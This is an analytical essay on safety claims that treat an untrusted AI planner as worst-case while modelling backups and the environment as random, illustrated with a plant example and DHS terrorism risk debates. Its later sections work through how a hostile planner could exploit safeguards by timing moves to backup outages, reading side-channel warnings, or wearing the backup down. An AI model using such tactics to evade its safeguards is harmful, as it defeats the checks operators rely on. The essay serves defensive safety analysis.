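# Mixing stochastic and adversarial assumptions in safety analyses of AI systems

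## A safety claim with one random part and one worst-case part

Safety engineers often express a system's safety as a probability of harm. For critical systems such as aircraft flight control, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, sustained for 20 hours. To calculate such a probability, an analyst has to make assumptions about how each part of the system and its surroundings behave. The two standard kinds of assumption are stochastic and adversarial (or worst-case). Under a stochastic assumption, behavior is drawn from a probability distribution that does not respond to the system's weak points. For example, a valve sticks once in ten thousand openings, whether or not a given opening matters for safety. Under an adversarial assumption, the part or its surroundings take whichever allowed action is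 most harmful.

Analysts of AI systems often combine adversarial and stochastic assumptions. They treat one component, such as a learned planner or a language model, as if it always did the most harmful thing it could, and they treat the rest as random with known frequencies. We call this combination of a worst-case component and a stochastic environment the split. The component is the part of the system whose behaviour the analyst does not trust. The environment is everything outside the component and its safeguards that affects the outcome, including users, inputs, hardware faults and weather. For Bloomfield and Rushby, an autopilot's environment includes the rest of the airplane, the aerodynamics, the people on board and the sensors "with their failure modes and frequencies", which is already a stochastic assumption because it assigns frequencies to failures.

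Suppose an untrusted planner runs a plant for 100 hours and may make one dangerous move during that time. The move does harm only if a backup system is down at that moment. The backup has a 1% chance of being down in any hour, independently of the other hours. In this example, the planner is the component, the backup is a safeguard, and the faults that take the backup down are part of the environment. If the planner cannot see the backup, it causes harm with probability at most 1%, however clever it is, because the backup is equally likely to be down whichever hour the planner picks.

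### Chance, ignorance, open choice and hostility

Someone who cannot predict what a system will do next may be in any of four situations, and people mix them up constantly.

Randomness with known odds is the easiest to handle. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous car that accelerates under a fixed force. The speed it reaches varies from run to run, following a distribution, and collecting more data does not remove this variation. The usual model for decisions under this kind of randomness is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state.

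Sometimes the odds are unknown. Suppose the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, and nobody knows which values are likelier. The mass affects the acceleration, but Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for putting a probability on the result. Better measurements would reduce this uncertainty, but not the spread in speeds. In the plant, the figure of 0.01 might come from a limited maintenance record, and the true rate might be 0.005 or 0.03. An analyst can then keep an uncertainty set of candidate distributions instead of a single one.

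Computer scientists use the term nondeterminism for choices that nothing constrains and that serve no goal. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2023) gives sequences of user inputs and the order in which concurrent processes run as examples. The modeller lists what could happen without assigning probabilities.

Unlike random noise, an attacker has a goal. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise on the line corrupts the message, the checksum stops matching and Bob can tell. But an attacker who rewrites the message can recompute the checksum, so Bob sees nothing wrong. The checksum's excellent record against noise is therefore no evidence of how well it will detect forgery. To stop the attacker,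 Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

Safety calculations often treat nondeterminism the same way they treat hostility. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, consider a water tank that rain fills and consumers drain. Monthly rainfall follows a normal distribution, while monthly demand can be anything from a to b. To bound the probability that the tank runs dry within six months, they set demand at its upper limit b throughout, and to bound the probability that it overflows, they set demand at its lower limit a. The consumers aren't hostile, and no single pattern of demand is the worst for both questions. The "adversary" is a way to cover every possible pattern of demand, using a separate worst case for each harm. Nondeterminism treated this way is called "demonic". Zilberstein, Kozen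 and colleagues (2024), in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, count a program as correct only if the distribution of its outcomes is acceptable however an adversary resolves the nondeterministic choices.

An analyst can therefore assume the worst of a planner without implying that it is malicious. Lin and colleagues follow a common division, in which misaligned objectives belong to safety, along with software bugs, and adversarial modelling belongs to security, where somebody intends the harm. A safety claim with a worst-case planner departs from this division by applying a security assumption to a system that may have no intentions. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes the two fields as already overlapping, because attacks can produce the behaviour that safety work tries to prevent, which makes adversarial threat models increasingly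 relevant to safety.

### The form of the claim

The component acts by a strategy, a rule that fixes what a player does after each history it can observe. A strategy can use memory and it can toss coins. The split yields a claim of this form:

For every strategy s of the component, P(harm under s) ≤ e.

Here e is the probability of harm that the people responsible will tolerate. The form is standard in probabilistic model checking, where a program computes probabilities over every behaviour of a model. PRISM is one such program. According to its manual page *The P operator*, a bound on the probability of an event in an MDP must hold "for all possible policies/strategies". (Strategies are also called policies, schedulers or adversaries.) The user can also request the maximum probability and a strategy that attains it. Kwiatkowska and Parker list the instructions a controller issues at runtime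 among the things to model as open choices, and an untrusted planner fits that description well.

For the plant, checking the claim takes one line. A planner that cannot see the backup can do no more than pick an hour, possibly at random. Let s(t) be the probability that it makes its move in hour t. It makes at most one move, so these numbers add up to at most 1. The backup is down in hour t with probability 0.01 whatever s is, so

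P(harm under s) = 0.01 × (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(100)) ≤ 0.01.

Any planner that is certain to move at some point reaches exactly 1%, and timing makes no difference.

The order of the quantifiers matters because "for every strategy" stands outside the probability. An analyst first fixes a strategy, then works out how likely harm is under it. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) takes the same approach to distributed computer systems, fixing all the nondeterministic choices in advance as a particular "adversary" so that everything left is purely probabilistic. Such a model has no overall probability of harm. As *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* explains for an agent facing an adversary, each protocol the adversary might use has its own distribution, and there need not be any distribution over the protocols.

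Moving "every strategy" inside the probability gives a much stronger claim, that with probability at least 1 − e, the draws leave no strategy that could have done harm. With e at 1%, the plant falls far short of this. In most runs of 100 hours the backup is down at least once, and a dangerous move in that hour would have been harmful. The 1% figure is compatible with this because the planner has to choose an hour without knowing when the backup will be down, whereas a planner that sees the backup's state can wait until it is.

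Zilberstein and colleagues show the effect with a single fair coin. If the adversary names a side before the toss, it is right with probability exactly ½. If it names a side after the toss, with the same coin and the same options, it can be right with any probability it chooses, including 1.

### The all-random and all-worst-case alternatives

An analyst could avoid the mixture by treating both parts as random or both as worst-case. An all-random claim also assigns a probability to the planner's behaviour. Suppose tests suggested that the planner makes its dangerous move in one run out of 1,000, independently of whether the backup is working. Then the probability of harm is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. An all-worst-case claim assumes that the backup is down when the planner makes its move, so the analyst cannot bound the probability of harm below 100%.

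| Claim | Planner | Backup | Bound on harm in one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All random | moves in 1 run out of 1,000 | down with probability 0.01 | 0.001% |
| The split | any strategy that cannot see the backup | down with probability 0.01 | 1% |
| All worst-case | any strategy | down whenever that does most harm | 100% |

The all-random figure is a thousand times better than the one from the split, but only because it assumes that the planner's move is an accident. If there is anything like intent behind the move, that assumption fails for the same reason the checksum fails against a forger. The US Department of Homeland Security made this mistake in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk. It used event trees, a method for studying failures of engineered systems and natural hazards such as storms, and modelled the terrorists' decisions as random events. The probability of choosing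 an attack did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objected that terrorists choose their means and targets for the consequences and respond to the defences they observe. One of its proposed repairs, which is very close to the split, keeps probabilities for the chance events in the tree and turns every node where a terrorist decides into a choice that maximises expected damage.

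The all-worst-case claim has the opposite defect, which is that hardly anything can meet it. Real backups sometimes fail. If the analyst sets no limit on when they fail, the plant passes only if its backup is perfect or no dangerous moves are available, and the second usually means switching the plant off. Piribauer and Baier make the general point that a pure worst-case analysis is not very informative where probabilities are known or can be estimated. Even in fields that take worst cases seriously, engineers limit how extreme those cases can be. Bloomfield and Rushby describe designing for justified worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami, which is much smaller than the largest imaginable one.

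Fixed worst-case bounds are nevertheless common. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They found that the papers often represent uncertainty with sets and worst-case bounds instead of explicit probabilities. Probabilistic and statistical terms made up only 14.1% of the language needed to write down the assumptions. Li and colleagues complain that this often makes it unclear how much assurance against chance a guarantee offers, and they contrast a deterministic bound with a statement that the probability of collision is at most some ε.

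The split looks like a sensible compromise between the two. It requires probabilities only where somebody can count failures, as with backups and valves, and it doesn't require predicting what the component will do, which nobody knows how to do with much confidence. In the plant, this gives a weaker bound, 1% instead of 0.001%, but an operator can often accept that or buy a better backup.

### The five premises

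Li and colleagues define an assumption as a condition that has to hold before a guarantee proved about a model carries over to the real system. The 1% for the plant comes with five:

1. The component needs worst-case treatment: nobody knows enough about the planner to justify assuming anything milder.
2. The component can neither see nor steer the random draws: the planner does not know when the backup is down, and it cannot bring the backup down.
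3. The draws are independent: a failure of the backup in one hour does not change the probability of a failure in any other hour.
4. The probabilities are known: the backup really is down with probability 0.01 in each hour.
5. Nobody else is working against the system: no saboteur decides when the backup goes down, and no outsider tips off the planner.

The 1% figure depends on some of these assumptions more than others. If the planner were less adversarial than assumed, the figure would still be true, but pessimistic. Independence between hours isn't needed for a single blind move, since the sum above uses only the 0.01 for each hour. It matters if the planner learns something about earlier hours, or if the plant relies on two backups instead of one.

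Analysts have started to make claims of this form about language models and to state most of the premises openly. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a filter, or shield, between a model and the software tools it calls. They bound the probability that the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a database, within a set number of steps. The bound applies to every controller behind the filter, where a controller is any rule, possibly randomised, that picks the next action from the full history so far. A controller cannot use future outcomes. Baheri and Wei assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, rather than assuming independent draws. They also assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever issued it, and they explicitly exclude environments that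 adapt to the agent's identity. They do not assume that the odds are known. Instead, they estimate them from logs and take the worst case over all probabilities consistent with the logs at a chosen level of confidence.

On a small test grid with known probabilities, the certificate capped the risk at 7.2%, and the exact worst case over all permitted controllers was 0.9%. Three controllers then ran through the filter for 40,000 episodes each. The one playing the worst permitted strategy caused harm in 1.0% of its episodes. A competent controller and a random one both had a harm rate of 0.000, so an observer watching either would have learned almost nothing about the worst-case risk that the certificate bounds.

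A safety analysis can also drop other assumptions, such as independence, and keep the rest. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents with fallible checks, such as a detector of personal information that has some probability of failing each time it runs. Its upper bound on the probability of a policy violation holds however the checks are correlated. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) arranges the available models by what they add to a Markov decision process: adversarial behaviour (which gives a stochastic game), uncertainty about the probabilities, or limits on what the decision-maker observes. An analyst can add these separately or in combination.

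## Why the component is given the worst case

Assuming the worst of the plant's planner raised the bound on harm from 0.001% to 1%. An analyst who accepts the higher bound relies on the first premise, that nobody knows enough about the component to justify a milder assumption. AI safety researchers give several reasons for assuming the worst, often without separating them, and only some support the premise.

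### Reasons for assuming the worst

A low error rate is not very reassuring when an opponent is searching for the errors. Suppose ten capable engineers review every plan that the planner proposes, and they would wrongly approve one harmful plan in a million. That error rate would be excellent if the planner drew its plans at random. But a planner that is good at planning and aims at harm will look for the harmful plans that the engineers would approve, and it needs only one. Safety then depends on whether the planner can find such a plan.

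Another argument assumes that most of the available options are bad but that nobody picks the bad ones on purpose. Alignment researchers apply it to training, the process that adjusts an AI model step by step until it scores well. Many different models could reach the same score, and if most of them would pursue goals that the developers did not intend, training will probably produce one of those. But training does not favor the most dangerous of the high-scoring models, so the proportion that are safe matters. If half the models that training might produce were safe, the developers would have about an even chance of getting a safe one. A hostile planner could choose from whatever harmful plans remained, so ruling out half of them might achieve nothing.

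An analyst can assign a probability q to training having produced a harmful planner and still assume the worst about what such a planner would do. In the plant, a harmful planner causes harm in at most 1% of runs and a merely fallible one in 0.001%, so the bound becomes q × 1% + (1 − q) × 0.001%, which is about 0.1% when q is 10%. The split amounts to setting q at 100%. This is justified because nobody knows q, and it doesn't require believing that training usually goes wrong.

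Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason: it makes their results more general. When they invented public-key encryption, they asked whether two people could communicate privately while an eavesdropper read every message. A scheme that withstands this also works when there is only an occasional eavesdropper or, as with most messages, none. If no scheme had worked, they would have learned that privacy needs some other protection. The split has the same advantage. A bound computed for random errors doesn't carry over to a planner that chooses its actions, but a bound that holds for every strategy also covers a confused planner and a perfectly loyal one, so the operator doesn't have to find out which is running the plant.

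Worst-case thinking can also help decide where to direct research effort. Suppose the chance p of avoiding disaster rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances. The gain from a little more research is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so research is worth about 25 times as much when the outcome is evenly balanced. By this reasoning, someone who thinks success is likely should prepare for a world that is worse than expected, while someone who expects failure should prepare for a better one. This argument applies to how research effort is allocated and gives an analyst no reason to treat a particular planner as hostile.

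There are two reasons to assume the worst case only for the component. It may be optimising against its safeguards, and if a proof covers every strategy, the analyst doesn't have to predict which one the component will use. Two other concerns are good reasons to look harder for failures and raise their estimated probabilities, but they don't call for a worst-case component because nobody is choosing the failure. The first is that small risks add up, so a hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each leave a 63% chance that at least one happens. The second is that people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects.

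### Event nodes and decision nodes

Risk analysts had a long dispute over the same modelling choice after the Department of Homeland Security treated terrorists' decisions as random events in its 2006 assessment. The tool in dispute was the event tree, which starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of power at a reactor, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

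DHS added branches to the tree for the attackers' choices and asked experts to estimate the probability of each choice. The National Research Council, which reviewed the assessment, argued in 2008 that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", because terrorists adapt to the defences they see. Its committee also expected a first attack to change every assumption and parameter in the tree, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply.

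The committee's repair depends on the difference between two kinds of node. At an event node, chance determines the branch, and the node's value is the probability-weighted average of its branches. At a decision node, a player chooses the branch. If the player is an attacker, the node's value is the largest among its branches. The analyst works backwards from the ends of the tree, applying the matching rule at each node. Suppose one branch of a node leads to 10 units of damage with probability 0.95 and the other leads to 200 units with probability 0.05. The node's value is 19.5 units if it is an event node and 200 if it is an attacker's decision node.

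In the simplest version that the National Academies proposed, the analyst draws the tree from the attacker's point of view, so the defender's own moves appear as chance events, because the attacker is unsure of them. A more elaborate version gives the defender decisions too. The defender first invests in protection that the attacker can see, the attacker picks the most damaging option left, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investments have paid for. The defender is solving

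min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)],

where d is the defence, a the attack and m the response to it. The calculation needs the attacker's options, but it doesn't need the attacker's true goals. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the committee pointed out, the result for the defender only improves. The same holds for an untrusted planner, whose goals may be much harder to establish than a terrorist's.

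*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, complained that the event tree made deliberate attacks look negligible. The experts gave a small probability to each choice an attacker would have to make, and the product of several small probabilities is tiny. The paper argued that analysts using this method would have rated the attacks of September 11, 2001 an insignificant risk. Multiplying the probabilities is valid, because a full analysis also adds up all the paths, but the sum is an average. Suppose an attacker makes four choices with ten options each, giving 10,000 possible plans, and exactly one plan does any damage, of 1,000,000 units. If every plan is equally likely, the expected damage is 100 units, but an attacker who knows which plan works will do 1,000,000.

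### How fixed probabilities pick the wrong defence

Suppose the plant's planner can make two kinds of dangerous move. It can overfill a tank, which costs $60,000, or overheat the boiler, which costs $1,000,000. The operator can afford one interlock, a device that blocks one of the two moves completely. In the past, 99% of dangerous moves by similar planners were overfills.

| Interlock on | Expected cost of a dangerous move, at past frequencies | Cost if the planner makes the most expensive move left |
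| --- | --- | --- |
| Tank | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Boiler | $59,400 | $60,000 |

An analyst who puts past frequencies into an event tree will buy the tank interlock, since only one dangerous move in a hundred would then get through. The interlock is the right choice against accidents but the wrong one against a planner that aims to cause damage, because such a planner need not keep to those frequencies.

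An analyst who correctly predicts an attacker's current preference can still go wrong, because the attacker may learn something before acting. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which saves 900,000 lives if that plan succeeds, or lightly against both, which saves 800,000 whichever succeeds. Given what the attacker knows now, the attacker should choose B. Heavy protection against B would then save 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for light protection against both, so the defender protects heavily against B.

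Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, the attacker falls back on A. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, so it is the better choice. The targets and defences have not changed. The probability that the attacker tries A has risen from 0 to 0.4 only because the attacker did some research. Brown and Cox recommend keeping a set of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest.

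They also describe a risk ranking that defeats itself. Unlike a storm or a pump failure, an attacker can respond to the ranking. An attacker who reads the defender's list of five attacks avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and chooses the middle one. The attacks that the defender ranked most likely then have probability zero.

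### The defence of probabilities

DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored the attackers' intelligence. It argued that the committee was wrong to call the probabilities independent of the damage, because the analysts who supplied them had considered terrorists' objectives, how terrorists make decisions and the likely consequences. By its account, committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this. DHS also objected to the alternative, a decision tree that maximises damage, because it assumes an attacker who knows which early choices will lead to the most damage. DHS said that even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of sophisticated modelling. It argued that a realistic tree would use the damage that attackers *expect* from each choice, and that nobody had data on those expectations.

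Ezell, Bennett and colleagues developed the defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. They write that the tree can have decision nodes for the attacker only, the defender only, both or neither, and they think each option has advantages and none is "correct". They treat a probability as a degree of belief given what the analyst knows, and they see "no fundamental difference" between conditioning on knowledge of terrorists and conditioning on knowledge of machines.

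They also argue that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of the analysts who wrote it later asked the others what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. This is a good argument for writing probabilities down but a weaker one for using them as inputs, since experts who had agreed on the same sentence gave probabilities that differed by up to a factor of four.

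Many specialists sided with DHS. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt polled seven risk and decision analysts for DHS (2008). Five agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations, but wanted to add other methods rather than drop these. Ezell and von Winterfeldt asked about the methods in general, not about how DHS had used them in 2006.

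Ezell and colleagues concede that analysts need to reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change, and I think most of the disagreement stems from this need.

A defender choosing between two defences needs the attack probabilities under each. For the plant's interlock, the operator would need two figures instead of the single 99 in 100, one for each place the interlock could go, and nobody has observed this planner under either arrangement. DHS could at least draw on intelligence about what terrorists do. The operator of a new planner has mostly test results, which may not hold in the plant.

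An analyst can answer the fair complaint about all-knowing attackers without guessing at probabilities. If the component lacks some information, the analyst can restrict the claim to strategies that don't use that information and still assume the worst of those. The 1% bound for the plant, for example, covers the worst strategy available to a planner that cannot see the backup.

Analysts now face the same choice with AI. Jackson and colleagues find classical probabilistic risk assessment a poor fit for large language models because it assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance, and these models can fail in ways that hide the error. They describe one adaptation that replaces point probabilities from failure records with broad bands of risk and a written record of the assumptions. They also warn that the standard frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable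 characteristics and do not account for an AI system that is itself a threat.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between the stochastic and adversarial approaches. The analyst assumes that the opponent chooses its actions, but puts probabilities on its goals, resources and way of reasoning. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, which affects the outcome even after both sides have made their choices. The second is about the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources. The third is about how the opponent decides, which might be by calculating an equilibrium, following a rule of thumb or choosing at random.

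To get from these beliefs to a decision, the analyst draws a possible opponent at random, with a particular set of goals and beliefs, and works out that opponent's best action. After many such draws, the share in which action a comes out best serves as the estimate of its probability, π(a). The analyst then picks the defence d that maximises

Σ π(a) × ψ(d, a), summed over the actions a,

where ψ(d, a) is the defender's expected utility when defence d meets action a. The probabilities of attack are an output, as the committee wanted, and the expert judgement of the kind DHS valued goes into the beliefs about the attacker.

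In the interlock example, let q now be the probability that the planner picks the most expensive move left, and 1 − q the probability that it errs at the past frequencies. The expected cost of a dangerous move is $10,000 + $990,000q with the tank interlock and $59,400 + $600q with the boiler interlock. The two are equal when q is about 5%. An operator should protect the tank if sure that q is below 5%, and the boiler if sure that it is above 5%. The operator doesn't need to know q exactly, which is an advantage over both the event tree and the pure worst case.

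*Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to people who already have access to an organisation, probably the nearest human counterpart of an untrusted component. The method is attractive partly because the analyst solves the problem only for the defender. With five players, that takes four probability distributions, compared with 20 for the usual Bayesian game. In *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019) found that the method generally led to more caution about deploying automatic detection than standard game theory did. It also avoided the assumption that each side knows the other's preferences, but required more computation. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a traveller with a prior over types of opponent chooses a route through a network while the opponent can lower the payoffs. Simulated travellers gained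 from using the method.

The prior is the difficulty for a safety claim. Banks and colleagues call π(a) the hardest quantity to obtain, even for human opponents whose motives analysts can partly understand. The result is also an expected value under the analyst's beliefs, so it offers no protection if the analyst believed q was 2% and it is actually 50%. An analyst who can defend only an upper limit on q can still use that limit in a bound, but if the analyst can't defend any limit below 100%, the bound is the worst case.

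### What the worst case costs

Critics of worst-case models usually say they are too pessimistic. Banks and colleagues say that game theory leads to expensive protection because it assumes opponents will make the most damaging move, when they are often less ruthless or less calculating. The National Academies' committee admitted that its own model was very conservative for the defender, but said that this is "what good management does."

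Managers also have to keep the plant open, and the worst-case assumption can make that harder. A plant that operates all year completes about 87 runs of 100 hours. If each run independently has a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in the year is 58%. With the all-random figure of 0.001% per run, it is less than 0.1%. Few regulators would accept 58%, so under the worst-case assumption the operator has to buy a much better backup or stop using the planner, even if the planner is harmless. A worst-case design can also be worse in ordinary use. If the planner's dangerous moves are only mistakes, the boiler interlock costs the operator an extra $49,400 for each one.

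Real models may also be harmful only some of the time. A planner that attempts harm in one run out of ten causes it with probability 0.1%, so the 1% bound still holds but is ten times too high. To claim the lower figure, the analyst needs evidence that the planner attempts harm in at most one run out of ten in the plant itself, including in any situation where an attempt would succeed.

A model may also be incoherent, with no stable aim from one step to the next. How much this reduces the risk depends on how many steps the harm takes. Suppose harm requires three particular moves in a row, and an incoherent model makes each with probability 10%, independently. It completes the sequence one time in a thousand, while a model that consistently pursues the harm completes it every time. If the harm takes a single move, the incoherent model causes it one time in ten. Incoherence is therefore a stronger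 objection to assuming the worst case when harm requires a long plan than when it requires a single irreversible action.

A complaint in machine learning is that worst-case assumptions usually make a problem impossible to solve. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that must cope with arbitrary data can guarantee very little. Researchers can still assume the worst about one aspect of a problem, but they have to choose it from many candidates. The split is one such choice, and a different choice would give a different bound for the same plant.

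Some researchers reply that some modest goals are achievable even under a worst-case assumption. Nobody can guarantee accurate predictions on arbitrary data, but a learner can guarantee low regret, meaning it does not do much worse than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Preventing deliberate harm might be a similarly modest goal, though it is still unclear whether anyone can achieve it.

The best worst-case option is often easier to find, as others point out, because a single bad case dominates and the analyst can ignore the rest. But an operator needs an acceptable option, which is harder to find in the worst case, because any option that is acceptable there is also acceptable on average, while the reverse is often false. In the interlock example, the best worst-case choice is clearly the boiler, at $60,000. If the operator can tolerate no more than $20,000, neither choice is acceptable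 in the worst case, although the tank interlock is easily acceptable at past frequencies.

Machine-learning researchers have also tried a mixture much like the split. They made as few statistical assumptions as possible and assumed the worst case for everything else. The resulting method was too brittle to use in practice because its statistical assumptions were unrealistic.

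## What the component can see before it acts

The plant's 1% bound holds for every strategy available to a planner that cannot see the backup. It relies on the second premise, that the component doesn't learn the random draws before it acts and can't influence them. If the planner can see one status light that shows whether the backup is working, it can cause harm in 63.4% of runs, with the same equipment and failure rate.

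### Choosing before and after the draw

Let h(a, w) be the harm when the component takes action a and the random draw comes out as w. A component that has to choose blind can achieve at most

max over a of E[h(a, w)],

where E is the average over the draws. A component that sees w first can pick a different action for each outcome, so it achieves

E[max over a of h(a, w)].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. For any fixed action b and any draw w, h(b, w) is at most the maximum of h(a, w) over all actions a. Averaging over the draws preserves this inequality for every b, including the best blind choice. The gap between the two quantities is how much the component gains by seeing the draw before it acts. The gap is zero if the same action is best for every draw. In the coin example of Zilberstein and colleagues, it is ½, because a blind guess is right half the time and an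 informed one can always be right.

For the plant, let V(t) be the highest probability of harm when t hours remain and the planner sees the backup's state at the start of each hour. With no hours left, V(0) = 0. In any hour the backup is down with probability 0.01, and the planner then makes its move and causes harm for certain. With probability 0.99 the backup is up. A move would achieve nothing, so the planner waits and has t − 1 hours left. This gives

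V(t) = 0.01 + 0.99 V(t − 1).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − V(t) = 0.99 × (1 − V(t − 1)), so V(t) = 1 − 0.99^t. The probability is 1% with one hour left, 9.6% with ten, 21.4% with 24 and 63.4% with 100. An extra hour adds nothing for a blind planner, which can only swap one 1% chance for another.

The improvement needed to repair the bound changes too. If the planner can see whether the backup is working, reducing the risk to 1% per run requires a backup that is down in about one hour out of 10,000, a hundredth as often as the present one. A backup that is down a tenth as often as the present one would still leave the risk at 9.5%.

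A planner with a complete list of future outages would do no better than one that sees only the present hour, since both cause harm in exactly those runs that contain an outage. Foresight can matter in other cases. Suppose the planner has one move, which does $100,000 of damage for certain in the first hour, or $900,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing in the second. Without foresight, the planner does the most expected damage by moving in the first hour, because waiting does only $90,000 on average. With foresight, it waits only when the second hour's damage will be $900,000, so the average rises to 0.1 × $900,000 + 0.9 × $100,000 = $180,000. A theorem called the prophet inequality limits this advantage. If the component has one move, the hours are independent and it sees each hour's damage before deciding whether to move, then its best strategy achieves at least half the expected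 damage possible with foresight. An analyst can therefore calculate the damage with foresight, which is often easier, and overstate the expected damage by at most a factor of two.

### Partial sight and influence

A planner that can't see the status light may still pick up hints. For example, the plant might respond a little more slowly to harmless commands while the backup is down. Suppose the planner gets a warning in 90% of the hours when the backup is down and 10% of the hours when it is up. Before the warning, the odds that the backup is down are 1 to 99. The warning is nine times as likely when the backup is down, so it raises the odds to 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. A warning is almost certain to come within 100 hours, so a planner that waits for one before it acts causes harm in 8.3% of runs.

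| What the planner sees each hour | Highest probability of harm in 100 hours |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| A warning in 90% of down hours and 10% of up hours | 8.3% |
| A warning in 10% of down hours and no up hours | 10.3% |
| A warning in 90% of down hours and 1% of up hours | 40.6% |
| The backup's true state | 63.4% |

The signal with no false warnings catches only 10% of outages, yet it helps the planner more than the one that catches 90% but also warns in 10% of up hours. A patient component can ignore most outages, so false warnings matter more to it than missed outages. An operator who judges how serious a leak is by how often it reveals an outage would rank these two signals in the wrong order.

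A planner that can influence the random draws can do damage even if it cannot see their outcomes. Suppose it can raise the backup's failure probability to 5% in every hour by running the machinery hot. If it moves without seeing the status light, it causes harm with probability 5%. If it can see the light, it can wait for a failure, and the probability of harm over 100 hours is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A planner that cannot see the light also has a reason to wait if wear builds up. Suppose each hour of rough handling adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability in every later hour. After 99 such hours the backup has a 10.9% chance of being down, so the planner moves in the last hour.

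An analyst can include this kind of influence in a Markov decision process, but the model then needs a limit on how far the component can shift the probabilities, and evidence for that limit. If the planner can switch the backup off, it can raise the backup's probability of failure to 100%.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Computer scientists who study online algorithms classify opponents precisely by what they see. An online algorithm has to answer each request before the next one arrives. In paging, a standard example, a computer keeps K pages of data in a small, fast memory called a cache and the rest in a slower one. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, the computer has to fetch it, which counts as a fault, and the algorithm has to choose a page to evict.

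An algorithm is c-competitive if, on every sequence of requests, its cost is at most c times the adversary's cost, plus a constant. For a randomised algorithm, the costs are averages over its coin tosses. In paging, the defender tosses the coins and the opponent picks the requests, whereas in the plant the draws came from faulty hardware.

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguished three opponents, each of which knows the algorithm:

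- An oblivious adversary has to write down the whole sequence of requests in advance. Its own cost is that of the best way to serve the sequence with hindsight.
- An adaptive online adversary picks each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones. It has to serve each request itself at once, before the algorithm does.
- An adaptive offline adversary picks its requests in the same way, but serves the whole sequence at the end, as cheaply as possible.

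The two adaptive adversaries see the same information, but the offline one is stronger because it can choose requests that hurt the algorithm and work out its own optimal response afterwards.

All three adversaries are equally strong against a deterministic algorithm, because anyone who knows the algorithm can calculate its answers in advance. Suppose the program uses K + 1 pages, so that exactly one is always missing from the cache. If the adversary always requests the missing page, the algorithm faults on every request. The best policy in hindsight evicts the page whose next request is furthest away, and it faults at most about once every K requests. No deterministic algorithm can therefore have a ratio below K.

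An oblivious adversary cannot tell which page a randomised algorithm has evicted. The best ratio against it is H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows slowly with K. For a cache of 100 pages, it is about 5.2, compared with 100 for a good deterministic algorithm. This advantage disappears when the adversary can see the evictions. RANDOM, which evicts a page at random, has a ratio of K against adaptive online adversaries, and an adaptive offline adversary can raise this to K × H_K. With 100 pages these ratios are 100 and about 519, so against the strongest adversary RANDOM is about five times worse than the deterministic algorithm.

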